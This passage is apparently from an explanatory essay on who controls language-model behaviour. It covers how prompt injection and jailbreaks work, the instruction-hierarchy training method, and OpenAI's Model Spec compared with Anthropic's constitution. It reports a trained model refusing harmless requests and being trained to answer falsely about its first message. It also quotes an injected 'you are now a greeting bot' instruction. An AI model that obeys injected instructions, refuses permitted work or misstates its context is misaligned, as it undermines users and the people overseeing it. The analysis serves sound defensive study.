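Few-shot prompting and prompt injection both depend on data in the prompt influencing which task the model performs. Labelled reviews in a prompt, for example, are data, but they also show the model what to do with the next review. If data never influenced a model's choice of task, the model would be safe from prompt injection but unable to learn a task from examples. Instruction tuning probably made prompt injection worse in one respect, because it trained models to act on requests, and a request inside an email looks much like a request from the user.

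Wallace and colleagues distinguish several attacks by who is in conflict with whom. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party uses a web page, document or email to work against the user or the company. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the company's instructions, for instance to make a translation service do something else. A jailbreak targets the safety behaviour that the developer trained into the model. All three give someone more power to specify the model's behaviour than the developer or the company intended.

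### Ranking instructions by source

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by where they come from. The system message, in which a company sets up its product, ranks highest. The user's messages come next, and web pages and other tool outputs come last. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits the higher-ranking ones. For example, a model set up as a car salesman by the system message should reply in Spanish if the user asks it to, but it shouldn't follow the user's instruction to sell a car for $1.

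"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two methods of generating training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first, for compatible instructions, splits a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, places them at different levels of the hierarchy, and trains the model to respond as it would to the whole request. The second, for conflicting instructions, trains the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if there is no way to proceed.

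In one training example, the system message asks for the main verbs in some sentences, and the user's text says that the model is now a greeting bot and should output only a greeting. The right answer is a list of the verbs in the user's text, "are" and "output". To get answers like this, the researchers added a prompt telling a model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases in which the injection still worked, then trained the model on the rest without the added prompt. This is another use of context distillation, here with a prompt about whose instructions to follow.

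Training improved the model's defence against attempts to extract its system message by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. The trained model also sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests, a problem they expected to fix with more data.

The method makes injection less likely to succeed, but its separation of instructions from data is a learned tendency that can fail, unlike the separate channels of a database. Someone must also judge which instructions conflict, and Wallace and colleagues did so in ways that favour the company over the user. They classify a question about the Navier–Stokes equation as one that the car salesman shouldn't answer, though answering would harm nobody. In another example, a user asks what the first message of the chat contains, and the model is trained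 to reply falsely that it is the user's own message, which protects the company's instructions.

The lowest rank also causes difficulties, because users often want a model to act on text at that rank. For training, the researchers assumed a model should ignore every instruction on a web page, although they also give "Click here for the Philadelphia 76ers score" as an example of one it should follow. Someone who asks an assistant to do whatever Bob's last email requests has given the email some of their own authority, but the model can't determine how much from a ranking based only on source.

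The 2026 paper on multi-level hierarchies extends the approach to five levels and argues that a violation near the top is more serious than one near the bottom, so training should penalise it more. More levels allow finer distinctions among sources, but someone still has to decide what belongs at each level.

### What the published rules let others change

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document explaining who specifies a model's behaviour once a prompt can do it. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution and published a new version in January 2026.

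| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| What others cannot change | Root-level rules, which come only from the Spec | A few hard constraints, such as never giving serious help with weapons of mass casualties |
| What companies building products can change | Most defaults, within OpenAI's rules | Most defaults, within Anthropic's policies, and how far users may change them |
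| What users can change | Many defaults, within the company's limits | Some defaults, with less latitude than companies unless a company grants more |
| Standing of documents and tool outputs | Context, with no authority of their own by default | Information to consider, not commands |

The order of authority is almost the same in both. The model's developer sets the outer limits, the company building a product works within them, and the user works within what remains. In OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, published in March 2026, a fixed safety boundary rules out helping a user make a bomb. A user who asks for insulting jokes about themselves should generally get them, because OpenAI ranks its policy against abuse below the user's request.

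Users can override a default that is a user-level principle only by saying so explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The difference matters when a model has to guess what a user wants. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a user may ask for political news from a particular point of view. But the model shouldn't slant its coverage just because a user once mentioned being a committed Democrat.

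A user's earlier and later instructions can also conflict. Suppose someone tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should check with the user first, but it should place the order if the user says to ignore the earlier rule. Mowshowitz would let people bind themselves more firmly. Either policy is defensible, but users can choose the firmer one only if OpenAI allows it.

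Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the latest revision has widened the gap. In one of Anthropic's examples, an airline's system message forbids discussing the weather. Claude should assume the airline has a plausible business reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays, even though the instruction could look like withholding useful information. Companies get less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be. Anthropic also lists some protections that companies can't remove. For instance, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

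OpenAI has also moved some way towards judgement. It now puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values, which means more than following instructions literally. For example, a model helping a user compare job offers may consider the user's earlier remark about wanting predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that good style depends on the user's preferences.

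This could return some control to users by making their circumstances count for more, but it also gives more weight to the model's idea of what they want, which comes largely from training. In the Spec, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, and says the model should raise doubts with the user rather than act on its prediction.

These documents describe what the two companies are aiming for. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. OpenAI invites public comment on the rules but decides itself how to change them. It revised the Spec on 18 August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), only ten weeks before the October version. The October version moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level,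 where only OpenAI could change it, to the user level, where users can.

### How far control widened

With prompting, more people can choose what a model does than could in 2019. The beginners who struggled to describe a small function could not have collected a labelled dataset and trained a network on it. The same model can label private messages by author for one person and write a story about a frog for another, without any new training. Developers now train models to follow such requests, which gives users more control.

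The claim that developers still set the limits is also right about products like AI Dungeon, where a prompt could not remove Latitude's filter or make GPT-3 write the first reply. But the claim overstates how well those limits hold. Jailbreaks get past limits often enough that OpenAI has to train its models to resist them, and prompt injection gives some control to people neither the developer nor the user chose.

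The limits are weaker still when people can download a model's weights and run the model themselves, because they can then also write the system message and leave out the filters. The prompt that Lin and colleagues used to turn base models into assistants included an example of the assistant declining to help with torture, but someone else could write a different example. The developer's choice of training data still affects what such a model can do, but the developer can no longer control each use.

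Prompting gave users much more control over which task a model does than over what counts as doing it well. A user can ask for a travel plan in a sentence, but unless they also ask about visas or bad weather, whether the plan mentions them depends mostly on the model's training and the company's prompt. Few of InstructGPT's users could have known the preferences of the contractors who ranked its training responses.

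Companies that build on a model are in a similar position when its developer replaces it because, as Yang and colleagues note, updates often come without a clear list of changes and sometimes without notice.
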